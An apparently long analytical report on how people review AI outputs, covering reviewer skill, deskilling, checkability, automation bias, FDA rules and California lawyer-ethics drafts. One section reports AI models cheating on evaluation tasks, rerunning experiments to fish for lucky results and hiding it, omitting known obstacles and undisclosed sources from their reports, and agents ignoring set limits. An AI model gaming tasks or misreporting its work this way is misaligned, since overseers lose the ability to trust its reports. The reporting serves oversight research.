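It seems natural to require that reviewers be able to do the work they approve. North Carolina's engineering board comes close to requiring this when it says engineers must be able to reproduce an AI's output without AI. The main argument for such a rule is that people learn to recognize wrong answers by doing the task and making mistakes. The rule is also easy to apply, because an employer can test the reviewer on a problem without AI.

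The main argument against requiring reviewers to match the tool's ability is that it would rule out human review where AI is most useful, because the best tools would have no qualified reviewers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes at length. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

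Which argument is stronger depends on the task. A mathematician can check a proof step by step without being able to come up with it. Fermat's Last Theorem had gone unproved for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. None of the referees could have produced it, but they found a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the next year. A rule that reviewers must be able to do the task unaided would have disqualified all of them. A reviewer still needs some of the skill it takes to write a proof, because they must understand why each step follows and check that the theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

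A bridge calculation requires more. The reviewer needs to be able to set up the problem, though not to find the best design. Suppose an AI reports a maximum bending moment of 25 kilonewton-meters for a beam that rests on a support at each end, spans 10 meters and carries 20 kilonewtons per meter. The standard formula multiplies the load per meter by the square of the span and divides by eight, which gives 250. An engineer who could never have designed the bridge can find this error in a minute. But if every number is right and the AI has left out the force of braking trucks, only someone who could have listed the loads independently is likely to notice.

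Most of the work in a diagnosis is setting up the problem. The doctor has to ask what else could explain the symptoms, and the AI's answer may not mention it. A doctor who can't think of the alternatives can judge only whether the suggested illness sounds plausible. If the AI suggests a rare hormone disorder that the doctor would never have considered, and a reliable blood test confirms it, the doctor can still safely accept the suggestion. But if the patient had the rare disorder and the AI suggested something common, the same doctor would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

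Requiring a reviewer to be able to do the task unaided is therefore too strict as a general rule, but it is reasonable to require that they can say, without the tool, what a complete answer has to account for. Knowing this is a small part of finding a proof, a larger part of designing a bridge and nearly all of making a diagnosis.

A reviewer who is fully able to do the task won't necessarily review it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student answers, a task they had previously done themselves. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find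 points it had wrongly awarded.

### Whether the reviewer must understand how the model works

Reviewers could learn a tool's weaknesses by studying how it works or by reading a record of its errors. Canadian engineering regulators differ on whether the record is enough, and British Columbia's regulator is stricter than Newfoundland's.

An error record describes past cases, and the next case may be different. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. EDPS attributes the failure to unusual lighting and to obstacles underrepresented in the training data. A long record of safe driving would not have warned the driver of this weakness, but some knowledge of how the car recognized obstacles might have. EDPS also notes that many scholars prefer simple models, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions.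 A reviewer can read a decision tree and object to a particular branch, which is especially useful in fields like credit scoring, where reviewers have little independent sense of the right answer.

However, people rely on many things they don't understand. Nobody fully knows how lithium works, but doctors prescribe it for bipolar disorder because trials and long experience show what it does. Strictly requiring reviewers to understand a large language model's reasoning would amount to banning its use.

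Partial understanding can also mislead a reviewer. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a program recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. EDPS also cites research that found simple explanations of difficult tasks can reduce automation bias, so the effect seems to depend on the explanation and the task.

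Error records have a different weakness because they depend on what someone decides to count as an error. The research organization METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. A manager who heard only the highest figure might supervise the model much less closely than one who heard only the lowest.

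A reviewer doesn't need to know how the model works internally, but does need more than a single error rate. The tool's performance record should separate different kinds of cases and explain what counts as an error. The reviewer should also know what information the tool receives and what its makers designed it to do, because this helps to identify cases the record doesn't cover. For example, a doctor who knows that a program reads only the text of a referral letter knows that it had no image of the patient's rash.

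### How knowledge of the tool expires

An error record describes one version of a tool. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. By November 17, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and then published a safety report on its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A reviewer who learned GPT-5.6 Sol's usual errors in July would have been two generations behind before the end of the year.

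Recent models also sometimes misdescribe their own work, which is a problem for reviewers who rely on the description. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which the research group Epoch AI had Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each try to invent a new method of training AI models. Both struggled, and repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to do well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

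GPT-6 Astra, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, did better on the same task but based its method on a published one, evidently drawn from its training data, without disclosing the source. A reviewer who had learned from the older models to look for undisclosed reruns would also have needed to look for an undisclosed source.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's November finding that these two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. A reviewer who looked only at the overall results would have concluded that little had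 changed, but one who had relied on the older model to report a missing file would now need to check whether the new model had opened the file.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that research agents ignored explicit limits on exploration time and paper length. A reviewer can catch an overlong paper by counting the pages. But the reviewer needs a log of what the model did, or has to repeat part of the work, to catch an obstacle that the model left out.

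A reviewer should treat a model's account of its own work as part of the output under review, not as independent evidence about the case. Any list of a tool's known failures should state the tool's version and the date. When the version changes, someone can rerun the cases that failed before to see which still fail, although this won't reveal new kinds of failure.

### How subject knowledge fades

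Knowledge of the subject lasts longer, but using AI may weaken it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

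The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the later period the centers did 734 examinations with AI as well as 648 without it, about three-quarters more in total than before, and busier doctors may find less. Nobody assigned patients at random to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups of patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors' habits of attention may have changed more than their underlying ability. Either change would matter for a reviewer, because the AI misses some polyps and a doctor who searches less thoroughly is less likely to find them.

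People who learn a subject with AI may not acquire the knowledge in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who mainly had it write the code, so the loss seems to depend on how people use the tool. The quiz measured learning over a single session, not over years.

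Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma, because using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. They recommend deliberate investment in training and in maintaining skills over the long term. An employer could have reviewers do some cases without AI and compare their results from year to year. This would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Otherwise, though, the employer would be relying on a qualification the reviewer may have earned before the tool existed.

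### Three reviewers of one discharge letter

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is leaving the hospital after treatment for heart failure. An AI agent drafts the letter that tells her family doctor which drugs she should take, and it contains three errors:

- It prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim for a urinary infection while she continues to take spironolactone for her heart. Both drugs can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and together they can raise it enough to be fatal.
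- It says that her medication list matches the family doctor's records. The agent could not open those records, used a list from the previous year, and left this out.
- It says that her daughter will manage her pills. The patient told a nurse that morning that her daughter had moved abroad.

A ward coordinator who has used the program for months reviews the letter. They know that it sometimes skips a step without reporting it, so they check its log and find the failed request for the records. They have also spoken to the nurse, so they correct the sentence about the daughter. But both drugs are common and the coordinator has no training in pharmacology, so they don't notice that the combination is dangerous, and it stays in the letter.

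A cardiologist who treated the patient would remove the trimethoprim at once and would know about the daughter. But the cardiologist joined the hospital last week and has never used the program. They read that the medication list matches the family doctor's records and believe it, as they would if a colleague had written it.

A pharmacist working from another site knows both the drugs and the program. They remove the trimethoprim, find the failed request and ask for the records. But they have only the letter and the program's log, so they don't know that the daughter has moved.

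Each reviewer corrects two errors and leaves one, so each would look diligent to anyone who counted corrections. Whether the remaining error reaches the patient depends on whether the reviewer knows what they can't judge. The coordinator is the most likely to ask for help, because they know they aren't qualified to check prescriptions. The pharmacist may think to call the ward. The cardiologist is the most qualified of the three and perhaps the least likely to ask, because nothing in the letter looks unfamiliar.

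## Judging how checkable an output is

The same discharge letter can be far easier for one reviewer to check than for another. If it lists trimethoprim and spironolactone together, a pharmacist can see within seconds that the combination is dangerous. A ward coordinator could find the same warning in a drug-interaction database in a minute or two, but only if they suspected there was something to look up.

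*Checkability* means how easily and how reliably a given reviewer can find out whether an output is right. Ease depends on the time, records, equipment and outside help the reviewer needs, and reliability depends on how often the check itself gives the wrong answer. An easy check can be nearly worthless, as when a manager asks a colleague whether a sales forecast sounds reasonable, while a harder one, such as a biopsy, may settle the matter. Rating an output's checkability requires knowing who will check it and what that person will have in front of them.

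### A scale from formal proof to expert judgment

| How the reviewer finds out | Example | Usual cost | What may still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks every step | A formal proof | Computer time | The theorem may not say what people think it says |
| Looking it up | A citation | Minutes | The source may be mistaken or out of date |
| Recomputing it | A load calculation | Minutes to days | The inputs may be wrong |
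| Waiting for the outcome | A forecast | Weeks to years | The result may have been luck |
| Asking an expert | A strategy, or a diagnosis that no test can confirm | The expert's time | The expert may be wrong without anyone finding out |

Checks tend to give less certainty further down this scale, but they don't always need more resources. Even a machine check can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, describes how Anthropic asked its author to look at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was 13 million lines of code, and the author's computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

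Recomputing a result checks the arithmetic but not the numbers that went into it. Suppose an AI sizes a concrete footing for a column that carries 900 kilonewtons, and assumes the soil can safely bear 150 kilonewtons per square meter. With those figures, the footing needs 6 square meters, ignoring its own weight, so the AI's design of 2.5 by 2.5 meters is large enough. But if the soil figure came from a borehole at the other end of the site, where the ground is firmer, an engineer who only repeats the calculation could approve a footing that may sink.

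The outcome of a forecast usually arrives too late for the sign-off, and a few outcomes don't prove much. Suppose a program gives each of ten shipments a 90 percent chance of arriving on time. Even if those figures are exactly right and the shipments are independent, at least two will be late about 26 percent of the time, so two late shipments are weak evidence that the program is overconfident. Some outcomes are never observed. A bank that rejects a borrower on a program's advice won't learn whether that borrower would have repaid.

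At the bottom of the scale, the reviewer can compare the output only with someone's judgment. Doctors diagnose migraine mainly from the patient's account, because no blood test or scan confirms it. A second neurologist's agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than a test result would be, since both may have learned the same mistake. Similarly, a company that closes a factory on an AI's advice can't observe what would have happened if the factory had stayed open.

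### Why a legal brief is only partly easy to check

Most documents contain claims at several steps of the scale. Suppose an AI drafts a legal brief that cites 25 court cases. A lawyer with access to a legal database might confirm in half an hour that all 25 exist and that the quotations match. To check whether each case supports the sentence that cites it, the lawyer would have to read the relevant pages, which could take a day and requires some legal skill.

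Omissions are much harder to check. If the draft leaves out a recent ruling against the client's position, nothing on the page shows that it's missing. American lawyers generally must tell the court about a binding ruling directly against their client's position if they know of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it. A lawyer who checked only the 25 citations may not know of such a ruling until the judge raises it.

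Legal databases make this search easier by listing the later cases that cite an earlier one, so the lawyer can look for rulings that limit or reject the brief's main precedents. The lawyer still can't prove that nothing is missing, since the damaging case may cite none of those precedents. Whether the brief leads with its strongest argument is a matter of judgment, and even the final ruling may not settle it.

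A reviewer who calls a whole legal brief easy to check is likely to spend the available hour on the citations, because a made-up case is embarrassing and simple to find. But the client can also lose because of a relevant case that the brief left out. The reviewer therefore needs to rate each kind of claim separately and leave time for the ones that are hard to check.

The organization can also require the AI to provide details that make its output easier to check. A citation with a page number is faster to check than one to a whole book, and a load calculation that lists the source of every input lets the engineer look up the soil figure as well as redo the division.

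### What people had to judge in the Yang–Mills proof

Even the most checkable outputs leave some work to people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had worked with the theory for decades without such a proof. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. The other half, which concerns the "mass gap", is still open.

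The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts. On October 27, the experts declined to publish the 1,147 pages before checking them (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*).

The computer had already confirmed each step, so the committee did not have to do so by hand. According to the committee's November 3 statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the members were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal version with the ordinary written one.

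In a later statement under the same title, dated November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered one formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's AI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that the work did not properly credit the earlier research it rests on, which checking the logic would not have revealed.

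This review required people who already knew what the theorem ought to state. Arthur Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem. Michael Douglas had co-written *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), which put a simpler theory of this kind into Lean. Someone who understood Lean but not physics could have confirmed that the proof was valid, but would have been unlikely to notice that the test was too weak.

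Xena gives a small example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

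That mistake is relatively harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and someone will eventually ask why. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and everything looks fine. "Every student in the class passed" is true of a class with no students, and a formal theorem can be empty in the same way. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a project that writes the prize problems as formal statements, records a correction of this kind to its Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in April 2026. Its maintainers removed a different flaw from the same problem in June, but somebody reintroduced it in July and they had to remove it again in September. They also corrected the Yang–Mills statement that month.

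Sometimes the formal proof is of a different result from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state, let alone prove, the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the headline result, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" may wrongly assume that a computer has checked it.

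Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the statement false and therefore unprovable, but it gives less certainty than people expect from a formal proof.

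Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a library of research papers translated into Lean, states that a computer has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals. Most reviewers outside mathematics will never see such a precise account of what a machine has checked and what is left for them to check.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

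The formal proof spared the committee from verifying every step. An explanation of an AI's answer may not do the same for an ordinary reviewer. In several of the experiments on automation bias, explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking cheap enough to be worthwhile. A simplified version of the idea fits in one inequality. A reviewer will check an output if

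*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is what an undetected error would cost the reviewer, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a reviewer thinks 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and each missed error takes the reviewer five hours to repair. By these estimates, checking saves an average of 5.4 minutes per output (0.02 × 0.9 × 300). If a check takes 20 minutes, this reviewer will skip it. An explanation that cuts the check to 3 minutes makes it worth doing. But an explanation that only makes the AI sound competent may do harm, because it lowers the reviewer's estimate of the error rate and makes the 20-minute check seem even less worthwhile.

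The loss in the inequality, *L*, is the reviewer's own. A medical director who signs an unjustified denial may lose nothing, so even a check that takes very little effort may not seem worth making. Holding reviewers accountable raises *L*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference, since people could solve it themselves. When it was hard, an explanation that showed the AI's route reduced overreliance, because tracing a drawn route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake.

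A maze is an unusually favorable case, because anyone who traces the route will see whether it runs into a wall, so *q* in the inequality is close to 1. But many of the online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures didn't know what would have made a figure wrong. When *q* is low for that reason, reducing the effort of checking or increasing the reward won't help much.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. For instance, highlighting part of a chest X-ray shows the doctor which area influenced the model's answer but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia. Liu and Gao (2026), summarizing the evidence in *Trusting the Tool*,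 similarly write that explanations reduce overreliance when checking is easy compared with doing the task alone.

This may be slightly too strict. An explanation can reveal that a program misread an applicant's income, which is useful even though it doesn't establish whether the bank should lend the money. But here too the explanation helps because it gives the reviewer something to look up.

### Forty-six physicians and the AI's citations

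Citations seem to meet Fok and Weld's requirement, because they let a doctor look up a claim instead of having to reason through it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use citations. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. Then they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own.

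Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

The ratings of the citations were informative. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, CORA's answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when they found none. The physicians evidently used this information, and it helped them when CORA was right and hurt them when it was wrong:

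| The physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong at first, CORA right: adopted the right answer | Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. According to Chanda and colleagues, none of those sources can really have supported the answer, because it was wrong. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The physicians had looked at the evidence, as the designers intended, but checked only whether the passage seemed to fit.

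The physicians' trust in CORA was reasonable, though. The top row of the table contains 144 cases in which a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of them, or 84 percent. A physician who always switched to CORA's answer in such cases would have done better than one who never did. But always switching lets through the errors that a required review is supposed to stop.

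The counts also imply that CORA alone would have been right in about 87 percent of the 736 decisions, more often than the physicians it assisted. The doctors in the earlier trial of GPT-4 also did worse than the model alone.

The percentages for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 34.8 percent could plausibly be anything from 17 to 53 percent, although the gap between the two rows is too wide for chance alone to explain. A more serious limitation is that the physicians, not the researchers, determined which citations counted as supportive. They rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then judged the source generously. The study therefore shows that apparent support and deference are correlated, but not that the citation caused the deference. It also can't separate CORA's contribution to the overall gain from the effect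 of thinking about the question twice.

Participants also lacked some of the checks a doctor would normally have. They were told not to consult textbooks or colleagues, and the researchers hid the names of the sources. In a clinic, a doctor could open the full guideline and find the exception two paragraphs further down. It is less certain that a busy doctor would do so after reading a highlighted passage that seems to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in an AI's answers.

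AI reviewers can make a similar mistake. Liu and Gao asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool. When the notes included a false claim that the code contained a necessary safeguard, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points, although they could have checked the claim against the code.

### The FDA's test of independent review

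In American law, whether a clinician can check a program's advice helps to decide whether the government regulates the program. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without FDA clearance. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
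- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps programs that read mammograms under FDA regulation, no matter how good their explanations are. The fourth condition is likely to be the hardest to meet for many programs that work with text.

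The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that makers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it did in testing. The software should show relevant facts about the patient, including what information is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician would not have time to review the basis of the advice.

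This rule is more precise than most laws on human oversight. It accounts for a doctor's need for information and time, and it exempts makers from regulation only if they provide a way to check the output. It also means the FDA doesn't have to clear every program that looks up a dose in a published guideline, since a doctor can confirm the dose in a minute.

The FDA used to treat a single, specific recommendation from software as a reason to regulate it. Its revised guidance says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes the incentive to add a bad option just to escape regulation. But a doctor who sees only one option has to think of the alternatives unaided, without the reason to compare that a list provides.

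The basis of a language model's recommendation is also less definite than the test assumes. A dosing formula calculates its result from the inputs it displays, but a language model can show a guideline next to an answer that doesn't follow from it. Chanda and colleagues note that apparently relevant citations don't guarantee that the answer reflects the sources. The doctor may therefore be reviewing a plausible basis for the advice instead of the actual one.

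The fourth condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so a maker can meet it without measuring how often doctors reject wrong advice. A system like CORA, which answers written questions and shows the passages behind its answers, would have a good case for meeting it. Chanda and colleagues want evaluations of such systems to report separately on cases where the system is wrong and the clinician disagrees with it. In their study, the physicians could read every passage CORA cited but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

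## Deciding how much review an output is owed

The FDA's test covers only whether a doctor could check a program's advice, but professional rules must also specify how much checking the person who signs has to do. The rules for lawyers are a good test case because some parts of a legal brief are much easier to check than others. In 2026 the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, wrote two drafts of this duty within three months that differed on how much checking it requires.

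### California's two drafts

The California Supreme Court began the process with a letter, *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025). The court told the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 practical guidance on generative AI, which wasn't binding, into the enforceable rules. It also asked for any further guidance lawyers might need on AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without a person prompting each one.

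On March 13, 2026, the bar's ethics committee approved a first draft under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext (2026), a legal technology blog, pointed out that the draft made no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters. Read literally, it would require the same independent verification for an email about courthouse parking as for a motion to dismiss.

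The wording was even harder to apply to agents. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, imagines a lawyer who tells an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. A lawyer who verifies only the final draft may miss mistakes the agent made while planning, searching and correcting itself, but verifying every step would mean redoing the work by hand. The problem is real, though Stephens works for a company that sells technology to lawyers and so has an interest in the answer.

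The problem may be less severe than he suggests, because most of an agent's steps don't matter to the result. A search that found nothing useful needs no review. But the lawyer does need to know about the few steps that determine what the draft could contain. If the agent searched only federal cases, every citation in the draft could be genuine while the most important state ruling was missing. The lawyer could learn this from a one-line record of which databases the agent searched.

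On June 12, the committee approved a second draft, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). It requires a lawyer using AI to "exercise professional judgment over all aspects of that use", including the inputs and outputs. The duty to verify now applies specifically to legal authorities, such as court rulings and statutes. Lawyers must verify that any authority they cite to clients or other parties exists and is accurate. Before citing an authority to a court, they must also check that it isn't fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.

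Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the new competence requirements as broader, and they do cover the whole use of the tool, not only its output. But they require less for each output, because a lawyer could decide, using professional judgment, that the parking email needs no checking.

On August 6, the last day for comments, a Los Angeles lawyer objected to the new wording too. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, argued that "all aspects" could include hidden computations that no lawyer can meaningfully inspect. Morris would limit the duty to the material aspects and make the amount of review depend on:

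- how important the task is;
- how independently the system acts and what it has access to;
- how reliable its information is, and whether the lawyer can trace it to a source;
- whether anyone outside the firm will rely on the result;
- what an error would foreseeably cause.

The State Bar does not appear to have announced a decision on the second draft since then. The California Supreme Court has the final say over the rules. Meanwhile, the legislature passed its own law.

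### A statute and a ruling about citations

California's Senate Bill 574, signed on September 30, 2026, applies from January 1, 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and sets two levels of checking. Lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI outputs in general, but a lawyer responsible for a court filing must have "personally verified" every citation in it.

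The law firm Holland & Knight reads the stricter duty as covering every citation, whether it comes from AI, a junior lawyer, a paralegal or an old brief (quoted in Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). This makes sense, because a wrong citation does the same harm wherever it came from.

According to Morris, the July version of the bill would also have required lawyers to read the authorities they cite. The final version requires them only to verify those authorities. The difference may be small in practice, because Holland & Knight thinks reasonable verification may include confirming that the authority supports the point, which is difficult without reading at least the relevant pages.

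In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* (July 2026), a California appeals court had already ruled on who must do this checking. Law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the decision at length on his blog at Reason. A lawyer named Floyd had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He meant for his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had. Some were fictitious, including one attributed to the California Supreme Court.

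Floyd blamed a communication error. The judges replied that his plan would have been inappropriate "even if it had not gone awry", because the State Bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI outputs before submitting them to a court. They also cited an earlier ruling that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. They ordered Floyd to pay the court $1,500.

A paralegal with a legal database can tell that a quotation is fake as reliably as a lawyer can, and more cheaply. But Floyd was better placed to notice that the quotations stated exactly the point he wanted to make, even though he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. The judges thought this should have made him suspicious. The ruling is harder to justify for a citation on a minor point, where the lawyer has no such background. The judges referred in particular to Floyd's duty to review "the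 principal legal authority" for his argument, whereas the new statute covers every citation.

### The American Bar Association and New York

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, took a more flexible approach in July 2024. Under its Formal Opinion 512, how much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has AI summarize a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

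Testing an AI tool on a sample allows lawyers to use it for work that nobody could check in full. But a small test proves little. If the tool summarizes 5 percent of contracts incorrectly, a lawyer could easily find no mistakes in 20 summaries and then rely on 2,000, about 100 of which are wrong.

A flexible standard also takes work to apply. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, says that the ABA's opinion and similar state opinions assume resources that most law practices don't have. A large firm can set up a committee to examine vendors, keep training records and write a policy, while a solo lawyer has to do all of this personally. They might prefer a plain instruction to verify every citation.

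New York has separate documents on AI for courts and for legal practice in general. In 2026, its court system adopted a rule that lets lawyers use AI for court papers without special disclosure but makes them fully responsible for verifying the content (Lee, 2026, *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers*). California's statute, by contrast, requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI to the court.

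Delegates of the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The guidelines separately address the verification of AI-assisted work, court submissions and agents "authorized to act". They also define "consequential use" and "material use", so they seem to sort uses at least partly by their stakes. They advise on how existing duties apply and do not change New York's binding rules, according to *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article from the compliance software company Captain Compliance.

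### Four ways to set the duty

Underneath these rules are four views of what a reviewer owes an output. Most of the actual rules mix them.

California's March draft is the clearest example of *the same duty for everything*. The best argument for a uniform duty is that any other rule makes lawyers estimate an output's risk before they have looked at it properly, and they are likely to estimate badly when they are busy, as Floyd was in the middle of a trial. An email that looks routine may contain the wrong filing deadline. A uniform rule also stops a lawyer from arguing afterwards that the matter had seemed minor.

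But nobody can meet this duty if an agent has sorted 40,000 documents overnight. Lawyers who can't comply will probably sign anyway, which will make their signatures weaker evidence about the outputs they did check.

*Duty by stakes* is close to what Morris proposes. Reviewers have limited time, so they should spend it where a mistake would do the most damage. British Columbia's engineering regulator already applies this principle by requiring a second professional to review high-risk work. Under this approach, reviewers must still check important work even when it is difficult.

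Its weakness is that high stakes don't make an output any easier to check. If a family lawyer doesn't understand a tax strategy, requiring four hours of review instead of one may only make the rubber stamp more expensive. Morris partly allows for this by including traceability among the factors, but it isn't obvious how traceability should affect the duty. An AI claim that a lawyer can't trace to any source is riskier, which suggests more review, but it also leaves the lawyer less to review.

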